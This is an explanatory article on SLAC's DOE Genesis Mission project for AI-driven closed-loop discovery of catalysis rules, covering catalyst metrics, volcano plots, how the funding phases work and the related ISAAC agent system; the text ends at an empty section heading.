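# SLAC's Genesis Mission project on AI-driven autonomous discovery in catalysis

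## What catalysts do and what a closed-loop experiment is

On 8 October 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced new awards under the Genesis Mission, a programme it leads that uses artificial intelligence to speed up science. One award goes to a team led by SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in California that Stanford University operates. According to SLAC (2026), the project, "Closed-Loop Autonomous Discovery of Mechanistic Activity-Selectivity-Stability Rules in Catalysis", aims to connect "SI reasoning directly with experiments" and so speed up the scientific understanding of catalysis. The work has just begun and has produced no results yet.

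"SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which here means AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley, 2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the order changes the terminology without changing which technologies the law covers. Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intelligence greater than a human's, but the SLAC project's label does not imply that. Usage is still unsettled. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found "AI" in the listings of half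 of the twelve larger projects in the Department of Energy (DOE)'s October announcement. One entry in DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses both terms, with "AI Expert" in the project's name and "SI platform" for what it will produce.

### How a catalyst speeds up a reaction

A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Most reactions need this help because the starting molecules have to stretch or break some of their bonds before new ones can form, which takes energy even when the reaction as a whole releases energy. Chemists picture this as a hill between two valleys, with the starting materials in one valley and the products in the other. The height of the hill is the activation energy, or energy barrier, and only molecules with enough energy get over it.

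A reaction's rate depends exponentially on the height of its energy barrier. In the usual textbook form, the rate constant is k = A exp(−E/RT), where E is the barrier, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant and A a factor for how often molecules meet in a suitable way. If A stays the same, lowering the barrier by 10 kilojoules per mole at 25 °C makes a reaction about 57 times faster, and lowering it by 20 makes it about 3,200 times faster.

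A catalyst speeds up a reaction by opening a different route with lower energy barriers. It doesn't change the energies of the reactants or products, so it can't make an unfavourable reaction favourable. On a solid catalyst, the kind that matters most here, molecules from a gas or liquid stick to the surface, rearrange there in several small steps, and leave as products. The sequence of those steps at the atomic scale is the reaction's mechanism.

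Industry depends on catalysts. Woodward (2025), in *Dedicated beamline will support SLAC's growing catalysis research community*, lists fuels, plastics, textiles and water treatment among the things they make possible. Fertilizer production also needs them, because heat alone is a poor substitute. Ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertilizer, forms from nitrogen and hydrogen, and nitrogen molecules have one of the strongest bonds in chemistry. Enough heat would break that bond, but hardly any ammonia would remain at such temperatures. An iron catalyst lets the reaction run at a temperature where a useful amount does.

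### Activity, selectivity and stability

Speed is only one of the things a chemist wants from a catalyst. The SLAC project's title names three.

Activity is how fast a catalyst makes the reaction go. The most informative measure is turnover frequency, the number of product molecules each active site (a spot on the surface where the reaction happens) makes per second. Counting active sites is hard, so many groups report the amount of product per gram of catalyst per hour instead. In electrochemistry, where a voltage drives the reaction, the common measure is current density, the current per square centimetre of electrode.

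Selectivity is the share of the output that is the wanted product. Carbon dioxide on a copper electrode, for example, can turn into ethylene (the raw material of the commonest plastic), carbon monoxide, methane or ethanol, while the water around it turns into hydrogen. All of these reactions draw on the same supply of electrons, so electrochemists ask what fraction of the electrons went into the product they wanted. This fraction is the Faradaic efficiency:

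FE = z n F / Q

Here z is the number of electrons it takes to make one molecule of the product, n is the amount of product in moles, and F is the Faraday constant, the charge on one mole of electrons (about 96,485 coulombs). The top of the fraction is therefore the charge used to make the product. The bottom, Q, is the total charge that passed through the cell, in coulombs.

Making one molecule of ethylene from carbon dioxide takes 12 electrons, six for each of its two carbon atoms. Suppose 1,000 coulombs pass through a cell (a current of 0.1 amperes for a little under three hours) and the experimenter collects 0.5 millimoles of ethylene. Then z n F is 12 × 0.0005 × 96,485, or about 579 coulombs, and the Faradaic efficiency is about 58%.

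That figure is a share of electrons, which can be quite different from the share of molecules. If the other 421 coulombs all went into hydrogen, which takes only two electrons per molecule, the cell also made about 2.2 millimoles of hydrogen. Fewer than one in five of the molecules produced would then be ethylene. Both measures are correct, but anyone comparing two catalysts has to check which one is being used. Multiplying the total current density by the Faradaic efficiency gives the partial current density, the rate at which charge goes into the wanted product alone. This is useful, but it combines activity and selectivity, so an increase could come from either or both.

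Stability is how long a catalyst keeps its activity and selectivity in use. If the activity declines steadily, its half-life is the time it takes to fall by half. Another measure of stability is the turnover number, the number of product molecules an active site makes before it stops working.

These goals conflict, as an invented example illustrates. One catalyst starts at 100 units of product an hour and loses half its activity every 10 hours, while a second starts at 40 units an hour and takes 100 hours to lose half. Lifetime output is the starting rate times the half-life, divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), so the first catalyst makes about 1,440 units and the second about 5,770. But the second catalyst's total output takes about 38 hours to catch up with the first's. A laboratory that tested each for one day would therefore pick the wrong one, at least if replacing catalysts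 is expensive.

Raising the conversion rate can also reduce selectivity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reactor converts 60 units of raw material an hour and 80% of it becomes the wanted product. Running the reactor hotter raises conversion to 100 units an hour, but the side reactions speed up more than the main one, so selectivity drops to 50%. Output of the wanted product rises only from 48 to 50 units an hour, while waste rises from 12 to 50. Heat also tends to make small metal particles merge into larger ones with less total surface area, so the catalyst would probably wear out sooner. Which setting is better depends on the price of the raw material, the cost of separating the products and the cost of a shutdown.

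### The Sabatier principle, an example of a rule

The "rules" in the project's title are presumably general statements that chemists can use to predict how an untested catalyst will behave. The best-known is the Sabatier principle, which holds that a good catalyst binds the reacting molecules neither too weakly nor too strongly.

The simplest case is the production of hydrogen from acidic water at a metal electrode. A hydrogen ion picks up an electron and sticks to the metal as a hydrogen atom. The atom then leaves as half of a hydrogen molecule. The first step limits the reaction rate on metals that bind hydrogen weakly, because few atoms stick, and the second step limits it on metals that bind hydrogen strongly, because the atoms stay put. A plot of reaction rate against binding strength for many metals should therefore rise to a peak and then fall. Chemists call this a volcano plot.

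The principle also predicts where the peak should be. At the voltage where the reaction is in balance, the starting materials and products have the same free energy (roughly, the energy that determines which way a reaction runs). An intermediate with lower free energy is hard to convert further, and one with higher free energy is hard to form. *Challenges in Elucidating the Free Energy Scheme of the Laccase Catalyzed Reduction* concludes that, in general, with the best catalyst at this voltage, every intermediate has the same free energy as the starting materials and products. For hydrogen, that means a binding free energy close to zero.

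Real reactions often have a dozen steps, but one number can be enough to predict their speed. Suvarna, Laplaza and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPOCK Tool for Constructing Empirical Volcano Diagrams from Catalytic Data* that, within a family of similar materials, the energies of the intermediates and of the hilltops between them tend to be linearly related. One energy, which chemists call a descriptor, can then stand in for the rest. Where these linear relationships hold, chemists can place a new material on the volcano with a single calculation, before anyone has made it.

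Strong binding can also harm stability, because molecules that stay bound block the active sites and can eventually deactivate the catalyst, according to *The ABC of Generalized Coordination Numbers and Their Use as a Descriptor*. The paper also stresses that the principle is only qualitative and hard to quantify. One property of a surface can therefore affect more than one of the three goals, which gives some reason to hope for rules that cover them together.

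The hydrogen volcano also shows how a rule can go wrong. The chemist Sergio Trasatti drew the first one from experimental data, and many textbooks reproduce it. In *Volcano plots in hydrogen electrocatalysis* (2014), Quaino, Juarez and colleagues reexamined the evidence and found that every metal on the plot's downward slope grows an oxide film while it makes hydrogen, which nobody knew when Trasatti drew it. The film slows the reaction by several orders of magnitude. When they left out those metals and plotted newer data, only nickel and cobalt still showed the predicted decline. Other metals that bind hydrogen strongly catalyzed the reaction quickly.

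They argue that such metals hold hydrogen in two ways, one tight and one loose, and that the reaction uses the loosely held hydrogen. Copper, by contrast, performs worse than the rule predicts. Its binding energy of 0.1 electronvolts is closer to zero than platinum's −0.2, so by the Sabatier principle alone it should be the better catalyst, but it is a mediocre one. Quaino and colleagues attribute this to copper's compact electron orbitals, which barely reach a hydrogen ion at the distance where the electron has to jump across. Their explanation for copper relies on their own theory of the reaction, but their point about the oxide films doesn't. They still regard the Sabatier principle as sound, but as one factor among several.

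The data behind such plots are also rough. Quaino and colleagues put the error of a computed binding energy at about 0.1 electronvolts, or 10 kilojoules per mole. If the whole error carried over to the energy barrier, it would change the predicted rate about fiftyfold at room temperature. Measured rates for the same metal sometimes differ a hundredfold between laboratories. This scatter is large enough that someone who expects a volcano-shaped curve can usually fit one to the data.

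Suvarna and colleagues developed the software SPOCK so that people would not have to draw the lines of a volcano plot by hand. It fits the data with one, two or three connected straight lines and keeps the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes every extra parameter. On a classic data set for the breakdown of formic acid on metals, it found the peak at 77 kilocalories per mole, while the original study put it at 82. The team also tested it on published volcano plots that they consider false positives, such as one for oxygen production on single-atom catalysts.

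The team then used SPOCK to search for descriptors that nobody had reported, but the evidence for these is weaker. The two data sets for this search had only six catalysts each, while a volcano with two slopes has four parameters to fit and the team's own minimum is five data points per slope. SPOCK can also multiply, divide and take roots of the candidate properties to make new ones, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one will fit six points by luck. The descriptors it found are best treated as suggestions for the next experiment. A better statistical test probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with Trasatti's volcano, since the points did rise and then fall. That required observing the metal surfaces while they were working. An operando measurement, which can be made with X-rays, examines a catalyst while it is working and records its output at the same time.

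### The steps of a closed loop

A closed loop is a cycle in which software chooses an experiment, reads the result and uses it to choose the next one. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 directed DOE to build a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In catalysis, one turn of the loop has five steps.

The first step is to propose the next experiment, which the software picks using a model of how recipe and conditions affect performance. It might pick the recipe with the best predicted performance or one whose predicted performance is very uncertain, and Bayesian optimization is a common method for balancing the two. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that plans steps and uses tools to carry them out, can also propose experiments, perhaps after reading the literature.

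Next, a person or machine makes the sample. In an autonomous laboratory, where machines run the loop with little human intervention, a robot might mix metal salts, dry them and heat the powder. The sample doesn't always match the intended material, so a well-designed loop also includes a check of its composition and structure.

The catalyst then goes into a reactor or an electrochemical cell for testing, and instruments record what flows out, along with the temperature, pressure or current.

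To interpret the test, the software converts raw signals into quantities such as a turnover frequency or a Faradaic efficiency, and checks whether they are reliable. For an electrode, one check is that the Faradaic efficiencies of all the products should add up to about 100%. If they add up to only 70%, some product has leaked out or gone undetected, and a loop that accepts the measurement anyway will learn something false.

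In the last step, the software updates its model with the new result, and the cycle starts again. If a person reads the results and picks the next sample, the loop is open at that point, even if robots do the rest.

A closed loop can run only as fast as its slowest step, which for stability is the test itself. A single reactor that runs each sample for 100 hours gets through about seven samples in a month, however fast the software is. Running many reactors in parallel helps. Researchers can also run short tests and extrapolate, but the loss of activity soon becomes too small to measure reliably. In its first hour, a catalyst with a half-life of 10 hours loses 6.7% of its activity, one with a half-life of 100 hours loses 0.7%, and one with a half-life of 1,000 hours loses 0.07%. An instrument with an error of 1 or 2% can pick out the first but can't tell the other two apart. Extrapolation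 also assumes that activity keeps declining in the same pattern, but some catalysts hold steady for weeks and then fail abruptly. A fast loop is therefore much easier to build for activity or selectivity than for stability.

### Finding the best sample and finding out why it is best

A closed loop mainly needs a score to find a good catalyst. It can improve that score from round to round without identifying the mechanism, which may be enough if the aim is a better product from a known family of materials. The SLAC project's title indicates that it aims to find mechanistic rules, which is harder.

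Different mechanisms can produce the same data. A standard formula for a simple surface reaction is rate = k K p / (1 + K p), where p is the pressure of the gas, K is how strongly the surface binds it and k is how fast the bound molecules react. In an example with made-up numbers and units, one possible explanation is weak binding and fast reaction, with K = 0.01 and k = 10. Another is binding ten times stronger and reaction ten times slower, with K = 0.1 and k = 1. At any pressure up to 0.1, the predicted rates are within 1% of each other, so repeating measurements in that range would practically never settle which explanation is right. The difference matters to a chemist trying to improve the catalyst, because the first explanation implies strengthening the binding and the second implies speeding up the reaction. At a pressure of 100, the predicted rates are 5 and 0.9, so one measurement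 is enough to tell which explanation is right.

*Prospects for Using Artificial Intelligence to Understand Intrinsic Kinetics* (Medford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "many-to-one" challenge. In practice it is far worse than with two explanations of two parameters each, because a realistic kinetic model can have hundreds or thousands of parameters. Chemists can't directly observe most of the intermediates on a surface, and the rates they measure also depend on how porous the catalyst is and how quickly heat and gas move through it. Even one set of parameters that matches the experiments is hard to find, which leaves researchers little time to look for others that match equally well.

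Medford and colleagues propose automating the search for explanations as well as the search for samples. Their "self-driving model" would build many candidate mechanisms, compute what each predicts, and keep all those that agree with the data. They think between a million and a hundred million such calculations are feasible. Parts of this already exist. They describe work in which Bjarne Kreitz, one of the paper's co-authors, and others generated 2,000 versions of a model for cleaning exhaust gas over platinum, each with slightly different underlying energies, and compared them all with experiment to see which version of the underlying physics agreed best. It took a few hours on a computer cluster. The full system is still a proposal, and Medford and colleagues say few if any AI models cover catalysis all the way from electrons to reactors.

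Once several explanations have survived testing, the software can use the "propose" step to look for the experiment for which their predictions differ most, often one that an optimizer would never run. Suppose a loop has found a mixture of metals A and B that beats either metal alone. The B atoms may alter the electrons of neighboring A atoms, so that A binds molecules differently. Or B may carry out the first half of the reaction, after which the half-finished molecules drift over to A, which does the rest. A loop designed only to improve performance would make more samples close to the winning recipe, and both explanations would fit all of them. To find out why the mixture works, the loop could instead test separate grains of A and B side by side, even though that sample may well be a poor catalyst. If the first explanation is right, the benefit should vanish because the A and B atoms no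 longer touch. If the second is right, some of the benefit should remain.

This works only for explanations on the list. If B actually helps by stopping an oxide film from growing on A, the benefit would vanish with separate grains too, and the software would attribute the benefit to altered electrons. To detect the film, someone would have to measure the surface while the catalyst was running, or at least have thought of oxide as a possibility.

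## The SLAC-led project and the programme that pays for it

The phrases in the title "Closed-Loop Autonomous Discovery of Mechanistic Activity-Selectivity-Stability Rules in Catalysis" have fairly definite meanings, and taken literally they describe a demanding task. But a title isn't a work plan, and the SLAC team may narrow its aims as it goes.

### The title, phrase by phrase

The term "closed-loop" excludes using AI only to analyse the data afterwards, but it does not specify how much of the work the loop covers. The loop could include everything from mixing the ingredients to testing the finished catalyst, or only the choice of the next measurement on a sample that a person has made and mounted. The smaller version costs far less and is easier to set up within a few months.

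Autonomy matters most at instruments that run day and night, such as large X-ray sources. If someone who works 40 hours a week has to approve each step, the loop can use less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. To let the loop run without these approvals, people have to decide in advance what the software may do, such as how hot it may run a reactor, and how it should recognize a failed measurement.

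The team hopes to discover a set of "rules". Chemists have used AI to look for catalyst rules before. *Learning design rules for selective oxidation catalysts from high-throughput experimentation* (2021) describes one method, subgroup discovery, which searches a data set for limits on a few physical and chemical properties that together single out one group of materials. A made-up example is "surface area above 50 square metres per gram, and oxygen binding between these two values". A chemist can use such a rule to decide where to look, but it may not explain why the catalysts inside the limits work.

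"Mechanistic" means that an explanation is needed too, which takes extra work but is useful beyond the data set. For example, if a metal improves catalysts by keeping oxide off the surface, a chemist can try other metals that do the same, including ones the loop never tested.

The hyphenated term "activity-selectivity-stability" suggests rules that relate all three properties, so the team would need to measure all three on the same catalysts under the same conditions. Otherwise, a rule derived from one laboratory's activity data and another's lifetime data might only reflect differences between the laboratories.

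Testing stability is the hard part because the award is short. DOE's first review can come after six months, or about 4,380 hours. In that time, one reactor can finish four 1,000-hour tests. Ten reactors could test 40 catalysts, but still in four rounds, so the software would have only three chances to choose new samples using results from finished tests. The team will probably have to use shorter tests, harsher conditions that wear catalysts out faster, or early signs of damage that X-rays can detect before the output drops.

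The
project's title mentions catalysis but no specific reaction. SLAC says the work concerns processes that matter for energy and chemical production, which covers most of industrial chemistry. A rule for one reaction on one family of metals would still fit the title. That is a more realistic hope than a general rule, because the linear relationships behind volcano plots also tend to hold only within a family of similar materials.

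### The team and its probable link to Caltech

Brookhaven Lab (2026) names Dimosthenis Sokaras as the principal investigator and lists the project among 30 that it contributes to but other institutions lead. Sokaras is a physicist and senior scientist at SLAC who develops X-ray methods for observing catalysts in operation, some fast enough to follow changes as they happen. He studies catalysts driven by heat, electricity or light. His speciality is finding out what a working catalyst is doing, which fits the word "mechanistic" better than "autonomous".

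Berkeley Lab also lists itself as a partner, "pending final funding agreements" between DOE and the institutions that lead the projects. Like SLAC, Brookhaven and Berkeley operate large X-ray sources, so they may contribute measurements, though that is a guess. Both are also among the six national laboratories behind ISAAC, an AI system for catalysis that SLAC's *ISAAC* describes as combining measurements, theory and published research. ISAAC is an obvious candidate for the "reasoning" that SLAC wants to connect with experiments.

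DOE requires every team at this level to include partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories and DOE's shared research facilities; companies; and universities or non-profits. SLAC, Brookhaven and Berkeley all belong to the first group, so the team must have at least one more member from one of the other two.

The missing member may well be the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). On the day of the SLAC announcement, Caltech published its own release, *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026). It describes an effort to better understand how certain catalysts work, and its illustration shows a workflow that leads from an X-ray beamline through data-driven AI to improved catalysts. The effort builds on research by the Liquid Sunlight Alliance, a DOE-funded centre for making fuels with sunlight. Caltech leads the centre,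 whose major partners include SLAC and Berkeley Lab.

The release probably describes the SLAC project. The date, subject, X-ray beamline and partners all fit, and DOE announced only 18 new awards that day. The SLAC project is separate from the electrochemistry project that Caltech leads, which DOE selected in July and which starts from an automated electrode device.

If the match is right, it narrows down the chemistry. The alliance wants to make liquid fuels from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and nitrogen, so its catalysts mostly have to turn small, stable molecules into larger or more energetic ones. Selectivity is a central difficulty in these reactions, as the example of carbon dioxide on copper showed. The Liquid Sunlight Alliance's *A New Direction for Fuels and Chemical Synthesis Science* also describes combining AI with high-throughput experiments, in which machines make or test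 many samples quickly. The new project could then start from existing data and methods, which would help a great deal with only nine months to work in.

Berkeley Lab lists the project under "Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories", one of DOE's national challenges for the Genesis Mission. Catalysis would also have fitted under AI-driven chemical manufacturing, a separate area in DOE's call for applications that explicitly includes discovering new catalysts. The choice of challenge suggests that DOE will judge the project at least partly on how well its experimental method works, not just on what it finds out about catalysts.

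### What a Phase I award is for

Genesis Mission awards come in two sizes, and Brookhaven Lab lists the SLAC project under Phase I, the smaller. This makes it one of the six Phase I awards that the Department of Energy (DOE) announced in October. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the standard terms.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
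| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Team | Small, with partners from at least two of the three groups | Large, with at least one national laboratory or DOE research facility and one company |
| Purpose | Find out whether AI helps enough to justify more money | Pursue the approaches that look promising |

DOE derives the Phase II award range from the Phase I range. A nine-month Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 is equivalent to about $667,000 to $1 million a year. Phase II teams get roughly three to five times that, or $2 million to $5 million a year, for three years. DOE allows budgets outside this range where it considers them appropriate.

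Even the largest Phase I award is small for experimental science. Split evenly among four institutions, it would give each $187,500, which might pay for one or two researchers for the nine months. It wouldn't pay for a new X-ray instrument or a large robotic laboratory, so the project will have to rely mainly on existing equipment and software. Some partners may get nothing, because DOE lets unfunded institutions join a team if they contribute ideas.

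Awardees can use the Genesis Mission Platform, which offers AI models, software for building AI agents, and supercomputer time, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). In return, DOE expects teams to put their data and models on the platform, where practical, so that other authorized users can find and reuse them. A week after the October awards, Argonne National Laboratory hosted a three-day event to help every award team start connecting its work to the platform. *Mat3ra at the Genesis Mission Hackathon* (Martynenko, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that took part.

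A Phase I team has to build a working research process that includes AI and measure what the AI adds. DOE calls the hoped-for benefit "AI advantage". Its call for applications, which Grantable's *The Genesis Mission* reproduces, lists several ways to show it. A team can use well-prepared data to get better predictions or more insight, connect data and experiments more tightly to test hypotheses, or build new models and study how much they speed up discovery. It can also make experiments faster, show how performance improves with more data or computing power, or propose its own measure.

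None of these requires a finished rule about catalysts, let alone a better catalyst. The SLAC team could succeed in Phase I by showing that its loop distinguishes competing mechanisms with fewer experiments than researchers would otherwise need.

The loop's measured efficiency depends heavily on what the team compares it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loop needs 10 measurements to decide between two mechanisms, an experienced chemist needs 40, and a program that picks experiments at random needs 200. The loop is then 4 times as efficient as the chemist and 20 times as efficient as the random program. The comparison with the chemist is more informative, because laboratories don't choose experiments at random. The time needed to build the loop matters too. If each measurement takes an hour, the loop saves the chemist 30 hours per question, so three months of setup would save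 time overall only after many similar questions.

Measuring how performance grows with data could help DOE estimate what a larger grant would achieve. Suppose a model's prediction error is 20% after 25 experiments, 14% after 50 and 10% after 100. Each fourfold increase in data halves the error, so another 300 experiments should bring it down to 5%. This forecast would be shaky, since it rests on only three points and the curve may flatten out, but a nine-month project can realistically produce this sort of evidence.

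A Phase I project can also meet its official aim with a negative result. Berkeley Lab (2026), which leads 13 of the July projects, describes the task as rigorously evaluating whether these approaches can speed up discovery or improve predictions and experiments. A team that carefully showed its loop to be no better than a good chemist would have done what DOE asked, but it would also have given DOE no reason to pay for Phase II. Teams therefore have an incentive to choose comparisons that make their loops look good.

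### How a team moves up to Phase II

After six months, DOE makes a "go/no-go" decision on whether a Phase I project may advance. Teams can ask to postpone the decision by up to three months to finish planned work such as experiments, which could help with slow tests of catalyst lifetimes. If the SLAC project's nine months began on the day of the announcement, the decision would fall in early April 2027 and the award would end in early July. The real dates depend on when the funding agreements take effect. DOE said in the July announcement that selecting a project does not commit it to funding the project, and that it can withdraw a selection during negotiations.

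Passing the review makes a project eligible, but whether money is available in its area depends on what Congress provides. The Department of Energy (DOE) expects to choose "only a small fraction" of Phase I teams for Phase II, and the other projects will end. In the October round, DOE spent $159 million on twelve Phase II projects, an average of $13.25 million each. As a rough guide, another round of that size would have room for about one in 24 of the roughly 283 Phase I projects, even if no new teams competed. The odds are somewhat better if teams join forces. DOE lets a Phase II project combine several Phase I teams, drop members or bring in new ones.

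For Phase II, the SLAC team would also need to include a company, which is optional in Phase I. DOE expects companies to receive no more than about 20% of a project's budget, and those that take DOE money generally have to cover at least 20% of research costs themselves.

It is unclear when the team would have to apply for Phase II. The original call sets a deadline of 17 December 2026 for applications that result from Phase I awards of the 2026 fiscal year. DOE wrote the call in March, when it told applicants to plan for a start on 1 July. This project was announced on 8 October, only ten weeks before the deadline, so a six-month review would come long after it. The project may not count as a 2026 award, because the US government's fiscal year ended on 30 September. However, DOE includes the October projects in its "first-year cohort" and may be paying for them with 2026 money.

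DOE will presumably give the October teams more time, since a December deadline would force them to apply with almost no results. If the SLAC team missed that deadline, it might still be able to compete for Phase II. The call allows late applications, although DOE may reject them without review, and DOE planned a second competition for both phases in the 2027 fiscal year. Teams can apply for Phase II without having had a Phase I award.

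### The Genesis Mission's first year

The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year. The Department of Energy leads the effort through its 17 national laboratories and says it is building the world's most powerful scientific platform.

DOE funded the platform first, awarding over $320 million in December 2025 to start building it, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Two of its main parts are the American Science Cloud, a shared system for storing and analysing research data, and a consortium that prepares data and builds AI models for science. In February 2026 DOE announced a separate partnership with companies and universities, whose members contribute computing power, expertise or access to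 AI models.

On 17 March, DOE then invited applications for about $294 million in awards for research projects. Each institution could lead only one application per focus area, so some first had to choose among their own researchers. Stanford (2026), for example, gave its researchers until 30 March to enter an internal selection.

The response was the largest to any funding opportunity in DOE's history. Mat3ra, a materials-software company involved in three of the winning projects, says there were 5,000 submissions. On 22 July DOE selected 278 projects, or roughly one in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. One of the 87 was an earlier award to SLAC for using AI to recover metals from used lithium-ion batteries. SLAC (2026) also announced ten partnerships in other teams' projects that day.

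Nearly all the July awards appear to be Phase I. The largest is for a three-year, $60 million nuclear energy project. This is presumably Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads and Penn State describes as the first Phase II award. The October announcement added twelve Phase II and six Phase I projects. The Department of Energy puts the first-year total at 297, one more than the sum of the July and October figures.

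These awards add up to more than the $294 million in the call. If every July project except the nuclear one is in Phase I, the 283 Phase I awards cost between $142 million and $212 million, and the 13 Phase II awards cost another $219 million over three years, for a total of $361 million to $431 million. If DOE pays for Phase II in equal yearly parts, the first year costs $215 million to $285 million, which is within the $294 million. The rest would have to come from later budgets, so teams hoping to move up in 2027 would be competing for money with Phase II projects already under way.

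### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

The source of the money is in dispute. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, leads the Genesis Mission and also oversees much of the department's other research. In an interview a year after the launch, he "pushed back on reports" that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, American Institute of Physics).

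The known budget figures give some support to each side. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) examined the programme shortly before the July awards and found that most of the money comes from DOE's regular yearly budget or from funds that the national laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. Congress provided some new money in the tax and spending law of July 2025, with $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. The platform and the call for projects together come to about $614 million. Even if all the new money went into them, $349 million, or 57%, would have to come from elsewhere.

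So Genesis uses money that DOE could have spent on other research. It is less clear whether other research has shrunk as a result, because some of the work would have gone ahead anyway. IFP notes that part of the programme consists of continuing efforts that DOE's Office of Science already funded. DOE has diverted little money to the extent that it has only renamed old projects, but researchers who don't use AI have lost out wherever it has replaced ordinary grants with grants that require AI. The best evidence would be a comparison of DOE's spending on other research grants in each field before and after the launch.

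The SLAC award shows why the answer differs between the field and individual chemists. DOE has funded X-ray studies of catalysts for many years, so this money is hardly a loss for the field. But a chemist who wanted to study the same catalysts without a closed loop couldn't have applied for it.

The call's $294 million equals less than 4% of the Office of Science's yearly budget of around $8 billion, and some of that money came from other DOE offices and earlier budgets. But the pressure on the office's budget could grow as the Phase II projects continue. For fiscal year 2027, the president requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum technology, which would support Genesis. By early July 2026, the House subcommittee responsible for DOE had left that office out of its bill, and the Senate was still deliberating. Without new money, DOE would have to scale back its plans for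 Genesis or take more from its regular research budget.

### The criticism that Genesis has too many goals

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but thinks DOE has spread it across too many challenges. There are 26, ranging from fusion energy and water supply to building construction and the detection of smuggled nuclear material. The executive order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. DOE drew the challenges largely from research its laboratories were already doing. The call for applications then listed 21 topics that only partly overlap with the 26 challenges.

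IFP recommends that DOE choose a few goals, set numerical targets for them and concentrate on areas where government has an advantage over companies. Its main argument is that Congress has to justify new spending while the deficit grows, and a few clear successes would persuade it more easily than partial progress on 26 challenges. IFP also wants DOE to decide whether its priority is solving the challenges or building a platform for all scientists, because the two require different choices about data, software and staff.

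DOE had reasons to start broadly. Nobody knows yet where AI will help science most, and several hundred cheap trials are a sensible way to find out, provided DOE then stops the ones that fail, as the two phases are designed to allow. IFP itself acknowledges that choosing early would be difficult in practice because laboratories and members of Congress whose areas lost out would object. But a broad start works only if the results are comparable, and Phase I teams may propose their own measures of success. It would be hard to rank a catalysis project that halved its number of experiments against a fusion project that improved a forecast by 10%.

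The complaint about vague goals applies to the autonomous-laboratories challenge. IFP's summaries of some other challenges include numerical targets, such as cutting the operating costs of nuclear power by more than half or making electricity grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. Its summary of this one describes the goal only as using AI to carry out complex experiments faster, and gives no figure. The SLAC team will therefore have to set its own target, and how much a success means will depend largely on how demanding that target is.

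IFP also advises DOE to work out where it can still advance the field of autonomous laboratories and to leave the rest to industry. National laboratories pioneered autonomous laboratories for materials research, but start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised large sums to develop them.

The SLAC project does fairly well on this test. A start-up with enough money can buy robots and reactors, but it can't easily build an X-ray source like SLAC's, and IFP counts such light sources among DOE's particular strengths. Companies also have less reason to pay for general rules, which their competitors could use once anyone published them. The argument is strongest if the project finds out how catalysts work. If it becomes another loop that searches for the best recipe, a company could probably do the same work.

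## ISAAC, the catalysis reasoning system SLAC already runs

ISAAC (Integrated Scientific Agentic AI for Catalysis) is a system of AI agents intended to help chemists work out why a catalyst behaves as it does. SLAC leads the project and runs it with the Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The Office of Basic Energy Sciences, part of DOE's Office of Science, funds it through an initiative called AI Pathfinder. SLAC says the project is also meant to demonstrate what AI agents can contribute to the basic energy sciences more broadly.

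Dimosthenis Sokaras is ISAAC's principal investigator, according to the DOE Office of Science's *HR1 FY2025 AI investments*, a list of awards worth $87 million. Brookhaven says Sokaras also leads the October project. The list doesn't give amounts for individual projects, but the average across its 31 entries is about $2.8 million, nearly four times the largest standard Phase I award. "HR1" was the bill number of the July 2025 tax and spending law. The awards are probably part of the $320 million that DOE announced in December 2025, since insideHPC reports that the same law partly funded those investments. If so, ISAAC is about a year old.

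Argonne has built a separate system with a confusingly similar name, AISAC. Bhattacharya and Som (2025) describe it in *AISAC* as general-purpose software for running AI research assistants.

### A surface that changes while it works

ISAAC's website illustrates the problem with an electrode that turns carbon dioxide into ethylene in water containing potassium and bicarbonate ions. Chemists usually use copper for this. When the voltage is on, the metal's surface atoms can rearrange, potassium ions gather nearby, and carbon monoxide, which forms partway through the reaction, covers part of the surface. The arrangement that catalyzes the reaction may exist only while the experiment is running. SLAC calls it "a moving target" and notes that the catalyst, the electrolyte (here the salty water) and the interface between the two each follow different physics.

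No single instrument can follow all of that, so ISAAC combines several kinds of evidence. X-ray spectroscopy shows the state of the electrons, which gives clues about whether the copper is metallic or oxidized. X-ray and neutron scattering reveal how the atoms are arranged, including the water molecules around each ion. Neutrons are particularly useful for locating hydrogen, which X-rays hardly detect. Time-resolved measurements track changes as they happen. The remaining evidence comes from calculations and decades of published papers.

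Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* describes the aim as discovering how catalytic reactions happen, so ISAAC is meant to explain how catalysts work rather than search for the best recipe.

### Putting the measurements into one format

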